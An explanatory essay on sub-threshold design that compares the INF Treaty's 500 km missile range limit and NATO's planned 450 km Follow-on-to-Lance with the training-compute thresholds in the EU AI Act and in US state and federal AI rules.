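# Designing to the limit: the INF Treaty's 500 km ceiling, the Follow-on-to-Lance missile and compute thresholds in AI law

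## A missile range limit and the compute triggers in AI law

Sub-threshold design means choosing a product's specification so that it falls just below the figure at which a legal rule begins to apply. In 1987, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, and NATO, the Western military alliance, then planned a new nuclear missile, the Follow-on-to-Lance, with a range of about 450 km. NATO governments abandoned the plan in May 1990. More recently, several laws on artificial intelligence have imposed duties on developers once the computation used to train a model passes a fixed figure, and critics expect developers to stop just short of it.

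### The INF Treaty

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It entered into force on 1 June 1988, and by 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under it, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy organisation. After the Soviet Union broke up, its successor states took its place in the treaty.

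Despite the treaty's name, the ban covered missiles with conventional warheads as well as nuclear ones, as the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains. It applied to both ballistic missiles, which coast to the target after a short rocket burn, and cruise missiles, which fly under power like an aircraft. Missiles fired from ships, submarines and aircraft fell outside the treaty, so it prohibited launching a cruise missile with a range of 2,000 km from a truck but allowed launching the same missile from a destroyer.

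The INF Treaty defined the missiles it banned by two range classes (Reagan Library, 1987). A "shorter-range missile" had a range capability of at least 500 km and at most 1,000 km, and an "intermediate-range missile" had a range capability above 1,000 km and up to 5,500 km. The ban therefore included 500 km itself, but the treaty did not restrict the number of 499 km missiles a country could build or the warheads they could carry. "Range capability" meant the range that the treaty assigned to a missile under its own measuring rules, which could differ from how far the missile could fly.

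In each yearly compliance report from 2014 to 2018, the US State Department found that Russia was violating its obligation not to possess, produce or flight-test a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the INF Treaty banned. The United States withdrew on 2 August 2019, ending the treaty, and President Trump gave the Russian missile as the reason.

### Training compute, parameters and FLOP

An AI model of the kind these laws cover is a very large mathematical function. Text or images go in as numbers, and the function turns them into an output, such as the next word of a sentence. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside it. A large model has many billions of them. *California SB 53* (2025), a state statute archived in AGORA, a collection of AI legislation, defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts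 "and that helps determine how inputs are transformed into outputs".

Training sets these numbers. The developer starts with parameters at more or less random values, runs a batch of data through the model, measures the error in its output, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. The developer repeats this with further batches until the model has processed trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. All of this is arithmetic on numbers with fractional parts, which computers store in a format called floating point. A single addition or multiplication of these numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It measures the amount of work done, whereas a computer's speed is measured in operations per second.

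Lawmakers write these totals in scientific notation, in which 10^25 is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Each step in the exponent multiplies by ten, so 10^26 is ten times 10^25, and 10^23 is one hundredth of 10^25. A chip that performed 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak rate of a leading AI chip of 2023, would need about 317 years to reach 10^25. Ten thousand such chips would reach 10^25 in under twelve days and 10^26 in about four months. Real training runs take longer because chips seldom work at their peak rate.

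A rule of thumb connects compute to the size of the model and the amount of data. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is therefore roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

For a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) trained on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10^13), the estimate is 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a little under 10^25. For the same model size and 17 trillion tokens, it is about 1.02 × 10^25, a little over. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these, N in the formula is the number of active parameters, which can be a small share of the total.

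Legislators worry about what a model can do and the harm that might follow, and they use training compute as a stand-in for both. The California statute addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Nobody can measure that risk in a model that does not exist yet, but a developer can estimate training compute in advance, and models trained with more compute have generally been more capable.

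California's legislature came close to stating these reasons. The statute directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. In the statute's findings, the legislature wrote that the law should follow the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

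### AI thresholds in force or about to apply

The European Union's AI Act has two tiers of duties for general-purpose AI models, those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Under the lower tier, providers of all such models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act's articles contain no compute figure for this tier. The European Commission added an indicative one in its July 2025 guidelines, which treat a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

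The Act itself sets the compute figure for the upper tier, which covers models "with systemic risk". Article 51, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* copies from the EU's official consolidated text, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in this tier, when its training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and secure the model and its hardware against attack. A provider that releases a model openly, under a free licence and with its parameters public, is exempt from the lower tier's documentation duties unless the model is in the upper tier. The articles on both tiers have no revenue test, so they apply to companies of any size. They have applied since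 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, the day the amendment took effect, still has the 10^25 compute threshold in Article 51. Much of the news coverage described the amendment as a delay, but the delay concerned other parts of the Act. An online guide to the amendment, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*, records that the duties for "high-risk" AI systems moved back by 12 or 16 months, that the list of prohibited practices grew from eight to ten, and that the amendment rolled back nothing already in force.

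Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the figure, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably cross the threshold within months. The Commission does not need a new law to make the change. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary.

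The United States has no federal statute of this kind, but three states do: California with Senate Bill 53, New York with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with Senate Bill 315. Their core definitions match almost word for word. A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. A foundation model is one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. The operation count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer.

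Each state adds a revenue test. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Most of the burden falls on this group. A company that exceeds the compute threshold but has lower revenues has fewer duties. It must publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

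The laws differ in their deadlines, registration and audits. New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the earlier article, so descriptions of the law from 2025 can mislead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, enacted from Senate Bill 315, goes furthest by requiring large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York requires this, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

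| Rule | Applies from | Compute threshold | Revenue test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 10^23 FLOP (the Commission's indicative figure) | None | Technical documentation; information for companies building on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training content |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 | More than 10^25 FLOP (presumption) | None | All of the general-purpose duties, plus evaluation and adversarial testing; risk assessment and mitigation; serious-incident reports; cybersecurity |
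| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | All frontier developers: transparency reports; incident reports within 15 days. Large ones: published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments. Penalties up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also file a disclosure statement every two years. Penalties up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
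| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 (disclosure); 1 January 2028 (framework and audit) | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | As in New York, but with a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit. Penalties up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |

Only a handful of models are above the American compute threshold so far, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, another law firm's alert, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The alert also reads the state laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states. On that reading, a developer could not avoid the laws just by moving its headquarters.

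### Executive Order 14110

The 10^26 figure predates the state laws and comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reports had to cover training activities, the protection of the model's weights, and the results of adversarial tests. Both thresholds were interim, and the Commerce Department could replace them.

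The same order also used model size. Among other conditions, a "dual-use foundation model" had to contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". This phrase gives no exact cutoff. A model with 5 billion parameters clearly falls short and one with 50 billion clearly meets the condition, but the designer of a model with 12 billion would have had to guess. Parameter count also doesn't determine compute, since the formula above implies that doubling the training data doubles the compute without changing the number of parameters.

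President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before any of the three state laws existed. His own order on advanced AI, of 2 June 2026, instead sets up a voluntary government review of models before release and relies on classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). It does not define the "covered frontier models" it applies to, as Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review* notes, so it gives developers no published compute figure to stay under.

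### Caps and triggers

In both missile treaties and AI law, a threshold is a figure at which a legal duty, a presumption or a ban begins to apply. A cap is a threshold above which the rule forbids the activity. For the designer of a short-range missile, the INF Treaty's 500 km limit was a cap. The ban covered ground-launched missiles with ranges up to 5,500 km, and no report, fee or inspection could make one with a range of 600 km lawful.

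The compute figures in the table are triggers, meaning thresholds that impose duties but forbid nothing. A company may train a model with 10^27 operations and sell it in California and Europe if it does the testing, reporting and publishing that the law requires for a model of that size. New York and Illinois come closest to a prohibition. A large frontier developer there may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. But the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a developer can file one however much compute its model took to train.

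## Why the Follow-on-to-Lance was planned for 450 kilometres

NATO began looking for a successor to its Lance missile years before the INF Treaty, and at first its commanders asked for a range of about 250 km. After the treaty, they raised the figure to about 450 km, a little under the treaty's 500 km limit. The fullest account of the change is Larsen's Princeton doctoral dissertation, *The Politics of NATO Short-Range Nuclear Modernization 1983-1990* (1991). Larsen, a US Air Force captain, interviewed officials in Washington, Bonn and NATO's military headquarters between 1989 and 1991. Some of his account rests on their remarks, which he did not attribute by name.

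### From Lance to a requirement for 250 km

Lance was a ballistic missile that the US Army first deployed in Europe in 1972. Britain, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands also fielded it. A tracked vehicle carried and fired it, and its crew of eight needed 15 minutes to three hours to reload. Lance was meant to strike behind the enemy's leading units in support of a corps, a formation of several divisions that held one stretch of NATO's front. Its range of 120 km suited that job. In 1990 NATO still had 88 launchers and about 690 missiles in Europe, according to Larsen.

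Published figures for Lance's range vary. The Washington research institute CSIS gives 130 km. The Croton Institute, a private firm in Virginia, gave 125 km in a 1988 white paper now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, and quoted a newspaper there that gave 100 km. Larsen gives 120 km but converts it to 72 miles instead of about 75. The 450 km planned for the successor is about 280 miles, and a reader who mistook that figure for kilometres would think NATO had barely raised its earlier requirement of 250 km. By any of these figures for Lance's range, the successor would have flown at least three times as far.

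The decision to replace Lance dates from October 1983, when NATO's defence ministers met at Montebello in Canada. They promised to withdraw 1,400 nuclear warheads from Europe and agreed to modernise the weapons that would remain, listing longer range among the improvements they wanted. They left the details to Bernard Rogers, the American general who commanded NATO's forces in Europe. In March 1985 Rogers gave them a plan with four main programmes: longer-range nuclear artillery shells, a longer-range replacement for Lance, better bombs and aircraft, and a nuclear missile that aircraft could launch from a distance.

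Rogers wanted the replacement for Lance, which became the Follow-on-to-Lance (FOTL), to reach about 250 km. At that range, a launcher in one corps's sector could hit targets in front of the neighbouring corps. It could also be placed farther from the border, which supporters thought would give political leaders more time to decide whether to use it.

The US Army disliked the idea of a longer-range missile. The theatre commander would probably control any weapon that could fire across corps boundaries, and the corps commanders wanted to keep control of their own missiles. Larsen remarks that this was perhaps the first time the Army had opposed an artillery system for being too accurate and reaching too far. The Army issued its formal statement of need only in November 1987, after pressure from the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Reagan and Gorbachev signed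 the INF Treaty the next month.

### The treaty and the move to 450 km

The treaty eliminated two American missiles that NATO had begun to deploy in Western Europe in 1983, the Pershing II ballistic missile and a ground-launched cruise missile. Both belonged to the treaty's class for ranges above 1,000 km. NATO's commander kept a list of targets to strike in a war, including airfields, rail junctions, bridges and command centres in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. According to Larsen, without the two missiles the commander had to find new ways to cover a third of the priority targets on that list.

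How much this mattered is open to argument. Helga Haftendorn, a German scholar whom Larsen cites, thought NATO had deployed the missiles mainly for political reasons and that removing them had little effect on its strategy. Target lists were also less reliable than they looked. An allied officer at NATO's military headquarters told Larsen that earlier studies of the alliance's nuclear needs were "a game to justify limits that had already been set politically". Still, nobody had cancelled the list, and Galvin's staff had to plan against it.

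NATO officials had started looking for substitutes before the treaty was signed. In April 1987 the High Level Group, the alliance's advisory body on nuclear weapons, met to discuss how to make up for the missiles it expected to lose. For public relations reasons, its members spoke of "readjustment" and avoided the word "compensating". By November the defence ministers were considering two kinds of weapon that the treaty would still allow, ground-launched missiles with ranges below 500 km and missiles launched from aircraft, ships and submarines.

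General John Galvin, who had succeeded Rogers as NATO's commander, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 1 February 1988 that the treaty would limit surface-to-surface missiles to 500 km. He added, "I would like to get as close to that as I can." Galvin was calling for a 450 km missile well before October 1988, when NATO's ministers adopted that figure in the formal requirement that governed what the Army would buy.

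The alliance kept the 450 km range classified until after it had dropped the missile. Larsen's interviewees told him that officials did not want opponents to point to the range as a way round the spirit of the treaty. The figure was public by April 1988, when the *International Herald Tribune* discussed a 450 km successor to Lance. But the attempt at secrecy shows that the people who chose the range knew how it would look beside a ban that began at 500 km.

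### The papers sent to the White House

In May 1988 Robin Beard, a senior fellow at the Croton Institute, sent Colin Powell, President Reagan's national security adviser, the institute's white paper and an internal West German defence ministry paper. The ministry paper was dated 18 April 1988 and came in German with an unofficial English translation. Powell's staff added a covering memo. The file, now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library, records what some of the people involved wanted while the range was still undecided.

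The German paper mainly concerned a different weapon, a new conventional missile for the West German air force. It would have been used to destroy fixed targets such as airfields, command centres and supply bases soon after a war began. In the English version, the ministry's officials wrote that the INF Treaty's 500 km limit "should be fully exploited". In the slightly milder German version, the permitted range of up to 500 km *ist voll zu nutzen*, "is to be used to the full".

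The officials applied the same range to the nuclear missile. They wrote that the conventional missile's range, accuracy and survivability could carry over to the successor to Lance, and that a nuclear missile of maximum range would minimize unintended damage and the danger of escalation. They wanted two separate missiles so that inspectors could tell the nuclear one from the conventional one. To limit costs, though, they expected the two to share up to 70 percent of their components, which was easier with a common range.

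In the covering memo, Robert Linhard and Donald Mahley of the National Security Council staff told Powell that the Croton study demonstrated a German "requirement" for an FOTL with a range of 450 to 495 km, while the US Army was considering 250 km. They also corrected Beard's statement that FOTL should be conventional. According to the memo, the Germans wanted a conventional missile of their own with a range of 450 to 495 km, and had said privately that it would be convenient if any new nuclear missile were interchangeable with it.

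The upper figure in that band, 495 km, came from the treaty, whose ban began only 5 km higher. Airfields and bridges do not become scarcer at that distance from a launcher, so no calculation about targets would produce that number.

Beard urged Powell to support Technex, the West German programme behind the conventional missile, and the white paper favoured giving German industry a share of the work. Because he was promoting the programme, his claims about what Bonn wanted need other support. Some comes from the ministry's paper, which is in the file in the original German, and some from the White House staff, who drew on their own information about German wishes when they corrected him.

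### Lost targets and German soil

In the white paper, the Croton Institute also said that a 250 km missile improved coverage of targets by only 15 percent, while a 500 km missile improved it by 74 percent. It attributed these figures to unnamed "studies" and did not list the targets or give the baseline, which was presumably Lance. The 74 percent figure is for a range of 500 km, which the treaty did not allow, so a 450 km missile would have improved coverage somewhat less.

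Simple geometry suggests that the pattern is plausible even if nobody can check the numbers. Launchers stood some way behind the border for safety, and that distance used up a large part of a short missile's range and only a small part of a long one's. Suppose a single launcher stands 80 km behind a straight border:

| Missile range | Reach beyond the border | Area within reach beyond the border |
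|---|---|---|
| 120 km (Lance) | 40 km | about 5,000 km² |
| 250 km | 170 km | about 59,000 km² |
| 450 km | 370 km | about 246,000 km² |
| 500 km | 420 km | about 313,000 km² |

In this example, the 500 km missile adds nearly six times as much territory to Lance's coverage as the 250 km missile does. For a long line of launchers whose range circles overlap, only the added depth matters, and the ratio falls to about three. The Croton Institute's figures imply a ratio of about five.

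The same geometry explains why West Germans cared about range. East Germany was about 240 km across at the latitude of Berlin. A 250 km missile fired from 80 km behind the border there would have come down inside East Germany, while a 450 km missile could have reached Poland. West Germans of all parties objected to weapons that would explode only on German soil, East or West. They used the word "singularisation" for the danger that their country would bear a nuclear risk its allies did not share. Alfred Dregger, who led the governing Christian Democrats in parliament, complained in early 1988 that missiles with ranges below 500 km "always reach just from Germany to Germany". This was not strictly true, since Lance missiles fired from Bavaria could have reached Czechoslovakia, but it was close enough to the truth to influence voters.

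The INF Treaty sharpened the complaint because it removed the American missiles that could reach past Germany and left the shorter-range ones in place. Volker Rühe, Dregger's deputy, concluded that NATO should shift towards longer ranges and give up much of its nuclear artillery, whose shells would have landed almost entirely on West German territory. The *International Herald Tribune* article similarly argued that a 450 km missile could cover two-thirds of the main Warsaw Pact bases for air attack in Central Europe, and that NATO could then give up many of its short-range guns.

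For a time, German politicians who feared nuclear weapons on their own soil and generals who had lost their long-range missiles both preferred a missile with a range close to the treaty limit.

### What the new range did to the design

Before the treaty, the leading candidate for FOTL was the Army Tactical Missile System, or ATACMS, a conventional missile that the company LTV was developing. It fitted the Army's existing rocket launcher and could have taken a nuclear warhead fairly easily. With that warhead, its projected range was about 250 km, which met Rogers's 1985 requirement but fell 200 km short of the new one. The Pentagon gave up on a nuclear ATACMS in 1988 and began looking for another missile.

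A nuclear version of ATACMS faced a legal obstacle as well as the problem of range. In 1984 Congress had passed an amendment by Senators Edward Kennedy and Sam Nunn that stopped the Army from working on one, and it did not relax the ban until September 1987, when it allowed feasibility studies. Pentagon officials were still asking Congress to lift the rest of the ban in early 1988, but the new requirement made that effort pointless.

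One alternative was the Pershing IB, a shortened, single-stage version of the Pershing II, which the treaty had just abolished. Martin Marietta had worked since the mid-1970s on a single-stage successor to the older Pershing IA. In 1978 it added a second stage, and the design became the Pershing II. The company now offered the single-stage model for FOTL. When the United States destroyed its Pershing IIs under the treaty, it kept the nuclear warheads, and weapons designers at Los Alamos considered converting them for the new missile. Larsen lists other candidates, including an improved Lance, a nuclear version of the Patriot air-defence missile, a Boeing design and the French Hades.

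Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a new missile with the extra range would take longer and cost more than a nuclear ATACMS. The Army had little time, because it expected Lance to become unreliable after 1995. It planned to begin production in 1993 and deploy the first missiles in 1995, at a total cost of roughly $1.2 billion for up to 1,000 missiles and warheads. In December 1988 it chose its existing rocket launcher to carry them. Three companies submitted bids, including LTV, which offered a version of ATACMS, but the Army had not chosen a missile when the programme ended.

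### Whether NATO would have wanted the range anyway

A sceptic could argue that the treaty had little to do with any of this, because Lance was old and NATO had to plan a successor anyway. Lance was designed to last ten years, a period that ended in the early 1980s, and it suffered from metal fatigue, launcher breakdowns and corrosion from its liquid fuel. Frank Carlucci, then Secretary of Defense, said that its electronics would not last past 1995 and that upgrading them would cost more than replacing the missile.

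Calls for a longer range also predated the treaty. In 1979 the Dutch government proposed that NATO shift its emphasis from battlefield weapons to longer-range ones. The ministers at Montebello asked for more range in 1983, and Rogers specified a figure in 1985. In October 1986, more than a year before the signing, NATO adopted guidelines for using nuclear weapons that again favoured striking deep behind the front. American planners were meanwhile developing a doctrine of attacking an enemy's reinforcements before they reached the battle, and Lance's range was too short for that.

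All this explains why NATO wanted a new missile with about twice Lance's range, but not why the planned range then rose from 250 to 450 km. Lance's wear cannot explain the increase, because Lance was no more worn out in early 1988 than it had been a few months before. Larsen gives three reasons for the increase: the targets left uncovered by the treaty, the wish to fire across corps boundaries, and the German preference for a missile that would land outside Germany. The wish to fire across corps boundaries cannot account for it, because Rogers had chosen 250 km for that very purpose. The Germans had long preferred a missile that would land outside Germany, as Larsen notes, but their preference had not moved the requirement above 250 km while the Pershing IIs were in Europe. The difference by 1988 was that the Pershing IIs were going to be removed.

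The treaty seems to have created a need for a longer-range missile, by removing the missiles that had met that need, and to have capped the range of the replacement. Without the treaty, NATO would probably have built a 250 km missile and kept the Pershing II for distant targets. The 500 km ceiling was a binding limit, meaning one that changes what a designer would otherwise have built, only for a commander who had already lost his longer-range weapons. Galvin's testimony and the German figure of 495 km both suggest that some people would have chosen a longer range had the treaty allowed it. This is an inference, since nobody in 1988 had a reason to write down a range for a missile that the treaty forbade.

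### How politics stopped the missile

The INF Treaty allowed new missiles with ranges below 500 km, so a 450 km missile was lawful. Opponents of FOTL argued that it was a new weapon rather than a modernised Lance, and that NATO was coming dangerously close to a violation. The Soviet government also objected, and in May 1989 it threatened to stop destroying its SS-23 (Oka) missiles if NATO went ahead.

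The greater difficulty was that the missile had to be based in West Germany, where opposition was growing. In a 1988 poll, 68 percent of West Germans opposed new American short-range missiles, and by May 1989 the share had risen to 89 percent. In November 1988 Chancellor Helmut Kohl told Reagan that his government was ready to decide by the following spring, and he offered to accept a 450 km FOTL in return for deep cuts in nuclear artillery and talks with Moscow on short-range missiles. On 7 December Gorbachev announced large unilateral cuts in Soviet forces in Eastern Europe. In late January 1989 Kohl's party lost ground in the West Berlin election, and in February he asked NATO to put off its decision until 1991 or 1992.

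A second missile caused trouble for Kohl that same month. The press reported that West Germany was developing KOLAS, a short-range rocket designed to get round the INF Treaty and possibly able to carry a nuclear warhead. Kohl cancelled it at once, although Bonn had commissioned the first studies in 1985, before the treaty existed, and had conceived of the rocket as a carrier for conventional munitions.

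Congress doubted that it should pay for a missile that nobody had agreed to station. The Pentagon asked for $15 million for the programme in the 1989 budget and $33 million in the 1990 budget, and Congress granted half of each. Several senators wanted a firm commitment from the allies first, but the allies would not commit to a weapon that did not yet exist.

The dispute peaked in the spring of 1989. On 20 April Dregger and the foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, agreed on a plan for NATO to begin talks on short-range missiles soon and leave any decision on deploying FOTL until 1992. Four days later Genscher and the new defence minister flew to Washington to present it. The Bush administration, which thought it had just settled the matter with the allies, was furious. Britain opposed any talks because Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher feared they would lead to the removal of every short-range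 missile.

NATO's leaders met in Brussels on 29 May, and their foreign ministers negotiated through the night over three paragraphs. Under the compromise, the United States would keep developing FOTL, and the alliance would decide in 1992 whether to deploy it. Talks on short-range missiles would begin once the two sides had started to carry out an agreement on conventional forces. The talks could lead only to a "partial" reduction, a word the Americans insisted on underlining. Asmus (1989), in *The Politics of Modernizing Short-Range Nuclear Forces in West Germany*, judged that the deal might have defused the dispute for the moment but had not resolved the pressures behind it.

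Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in the autumn of 1989, and German reunification became likely. The argument for a 450 km range had been that the missile could reach past East Germany. By the winter, that meant aiming at Poland and Czechoslovakia as they became democracies, while a shorter-range missile would have hit East Germany, which was about to unite with West Germany. The Pentagon postponed the start of full engineering work from July 1989 to October, then to December, then to March 1990, and finally indefinitely. Its funding request for the following year was about four times the previous one, which hurt its case in Congress.

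In early 1990 a committee under the National Security Council concluded that no ally would ever deploy FOTL and that the president should cancel it for political reasons. Officials settled the matter by the end of March, and Bush announced the cancellation on 3 May. Reporters asked one question about it in a 45-minute press conference.

Larsen thinks the end of the Cold War only partly explains why the missile was cancelled. In his view, German opposition and congressional doubts had been building since well before the autumn of 1989 and would probably have led to cancellation at some point, and the revolutions only made it happen sooner. He also blames the Army, whose reluctance in the mid-1980s delayed the programme by at least two years and pushed its main decisions into the period when agreement among the allies was breaking down. If the Army had started work in 1985, it might have had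 a missile well advanced by the time of the treaty, though one with a range of 250 km.

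## How the treaty measured range, and other missiles built near the limit

NATO's 450 km requirement was the distance the Follow-on-to-Lance (FOTL) should be able to fly in a war. The INF Treaty instead defined a new ballistic missile's range as the distance of its longest test flight, and a new cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before its fuel ran out. For missiles that already existed in 1987, the treaty banned those it listed by name, whatever their range.

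### The measuring rules

Article III lists three American missiles (the Pershing II, the Pershing IA and a ground-launched cruise missile, the BGM-109G) and five Soviet ones, which NATO called the SS-4, SS-5, SS-12, SS-20 and SS-23. As the Congressional Research Service points out, these types stayed banned even if their owner altered them to fly a different distance. The United States could not have made a Pershing II legal by loading it with a heavier warhead and flying it 450 km.

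Article VI did let each side build a permitted ballistic missile with one stage "outwardly similar to, but not interchangeable with" a stage of a banned multi-stage missile with a range above 1,000 km. The Pershing IB, the shortened Pershing II that Martin Marietta offered for FOTL, would have had to meet that condition.

Article VII of the treaty, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), defined the range capability of a ballistic missile not on the list as "the maximum range to which it has been tested". This rule was fairly easy to check, because a ballistic missile follows a predictable path that the other side can track. But a missile can fly short of its full range if it takes a higher or flatter path, carries more weight or burns only part of its fuel. A country could therefore build a missile able to reach 600 km, test it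 to only 480 km and stay within the treaty, but its army would then have a missile that had never flown its full range.

A single flight of 500 km, however, could have made a whole type of missile illegal. Under Article VII, if one missile belonged to a banned class, every missile of that type did. Once a launcher had fired a given type of missile, all launchers of its kind also counted as launchers for that missile. One such test from an ordinary artillery vehicle could therefore have made the whole fleet of those vehicles illegal.

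The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along the Earth's surface, even if it had only been tested over shorter distances. This is closer to what the missile could do than its tested range, but much harder for an outsider to establish. A cruise missile can turn in flight or land early, and its maximum distance depends on its altitude and route. According to the Congressional Research Service, observers would be unlikely to learn the maximum from a single flight and would also need estimates of the missile's weight and fuel. The phrase "standard design mode" also left room to argue about which altitude and speed to assume.

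### How little separates 450 km from 500 km

Once its motor has burned out, a ballistic missile coasts like a thrown stone. Over flat ground with no air, a stone goes farthest when thrown at 45 degrees, and its range is then

R = v²/g,

where v is its speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. Turning the formula round gives the speed that each range requires, v = √(gR):

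| Range | Speed needed | Compared with the speed for 500 km |
|---|---|---|
| 250 km | about 1,566 m/s | 29 percent less |
| 450 km | about 2,101 m/s | 5 percent less |
| 500 km | about 2,215 m/s | – |
| 550 km | about 2,323 m/s | 5 percent more |
| 1,000 km | about 3,132 m/s | 41 percent more |

Range grows with the square of speed, so a missile designed for 450 km needs only about 5 percent more speed to reach the treaty's 500 km limit.

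The formula ignores air drag, the distance and height the missile gains while its motor burns, any steering or gliding on the way down, and the Earth's curvature. Accounting for the curvature lowers the speeds for 450 and 500 km by about 2 percent each and leaves the gap between them at 5 percent. The figures are too rough to design a missile with, but they show how sensitive range is to small changes in speed.

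Weight is the easiest thing to change. A rocket's final speed depends on the ratio of its mass before the burn to its mass afterwards:

v = u × ln(mass before / mass after),

where u is the speed of the exhaust and ln is the natural logarithm. Take an invented missile with 1,000 kg of solid fuel, an exhaust speed of 2,500 m/s, and 760 kg left after the burn, of which 400 kg is the warhead. It reaches about 2,099 m/s, and by the first formula it flies 449 km. With a warhead 60 kg lighter, it reaches about 2,218 m/s and flies just over 500 km.

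This missile would have been lawful if it had been tested only with the 400 kg warhead, but a single test with the 340 kg warhead would have made both versions unlawful.

### The Oka

The Soviet Union built the SS-23, or Oka, in the early 1980s. Its declared maximum range was 400 km, although upgrades could have increased that, according to *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (Chekov, 2024). Chekov, a researcher at the Moscow university MGIMO, thinks the treaty should not have covered the Oka. Under the test-flight rule, it would not have covered a new missile whose longest test flight was 400 km. But the negotiators put the Oka on the Article III list, so the Soviet Union had to destroy it.

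Moscow and Washington never agreed on why it was there. James Baker, the new US Secretary of State, argued about it with Gorbachev in Moscow on 11 May 1989, while NATO was quarrelling over FOTL. The UMD Digital Archive's *Soviet Record of Conversation between M.S. Gorbachev and US Secretary of State* (1989) preserves parts of the conversation but omits many pages.

Gorbachev said that Baker's predecessor, George Shultz, had insisted in April 1987 on including the Oka in the treaty, although its range was less than 500 km. Gorbachev said he had given way over the objections of his military staff, and that he and Shultz had agreed that neither side would deploy such missiles in future. Now, he said, the Americans were planning a missile "analogous to our SS-23".

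Baker had not been at the 1987 talks, so he asked Rozanne Ridgway, a diplomat who had. She replied that the two sides had agreed to count the SS-23 (Oka) as a missile with a range of more than 500 km and to have no systems of that range. She said they had not discussed a replacement for Lance. Marshal Sergey Akhromeyev, who had also taken part in the negotiations, answered that the Oka did not have a range of 500 km, that the Americans had known this, and that the missile had entered the treaty under the "so-called rule of type".

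The closest thing to such a rule in the treaty is the paragraph in Article VII that puts every missile of a type in the same class. It explains little here, because it could have covered the Oka only if at least one Oka counted as a missile with a range of 500 km. The physical difference between the two positions was also modest. By the flat-Earth formula, a 400 km missile needs 12 percent more speed to reach 500 km, and a lighter warhead could supply some of that.

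Baker did not press the point about range. He defended the new NATO missile by saying that the Soviet Union had far more tanks and, according to its own figures, eleven times as many short-range missiles. Gorbachev mentioned that the Soviet Union had not yet finished destroying its Okas.

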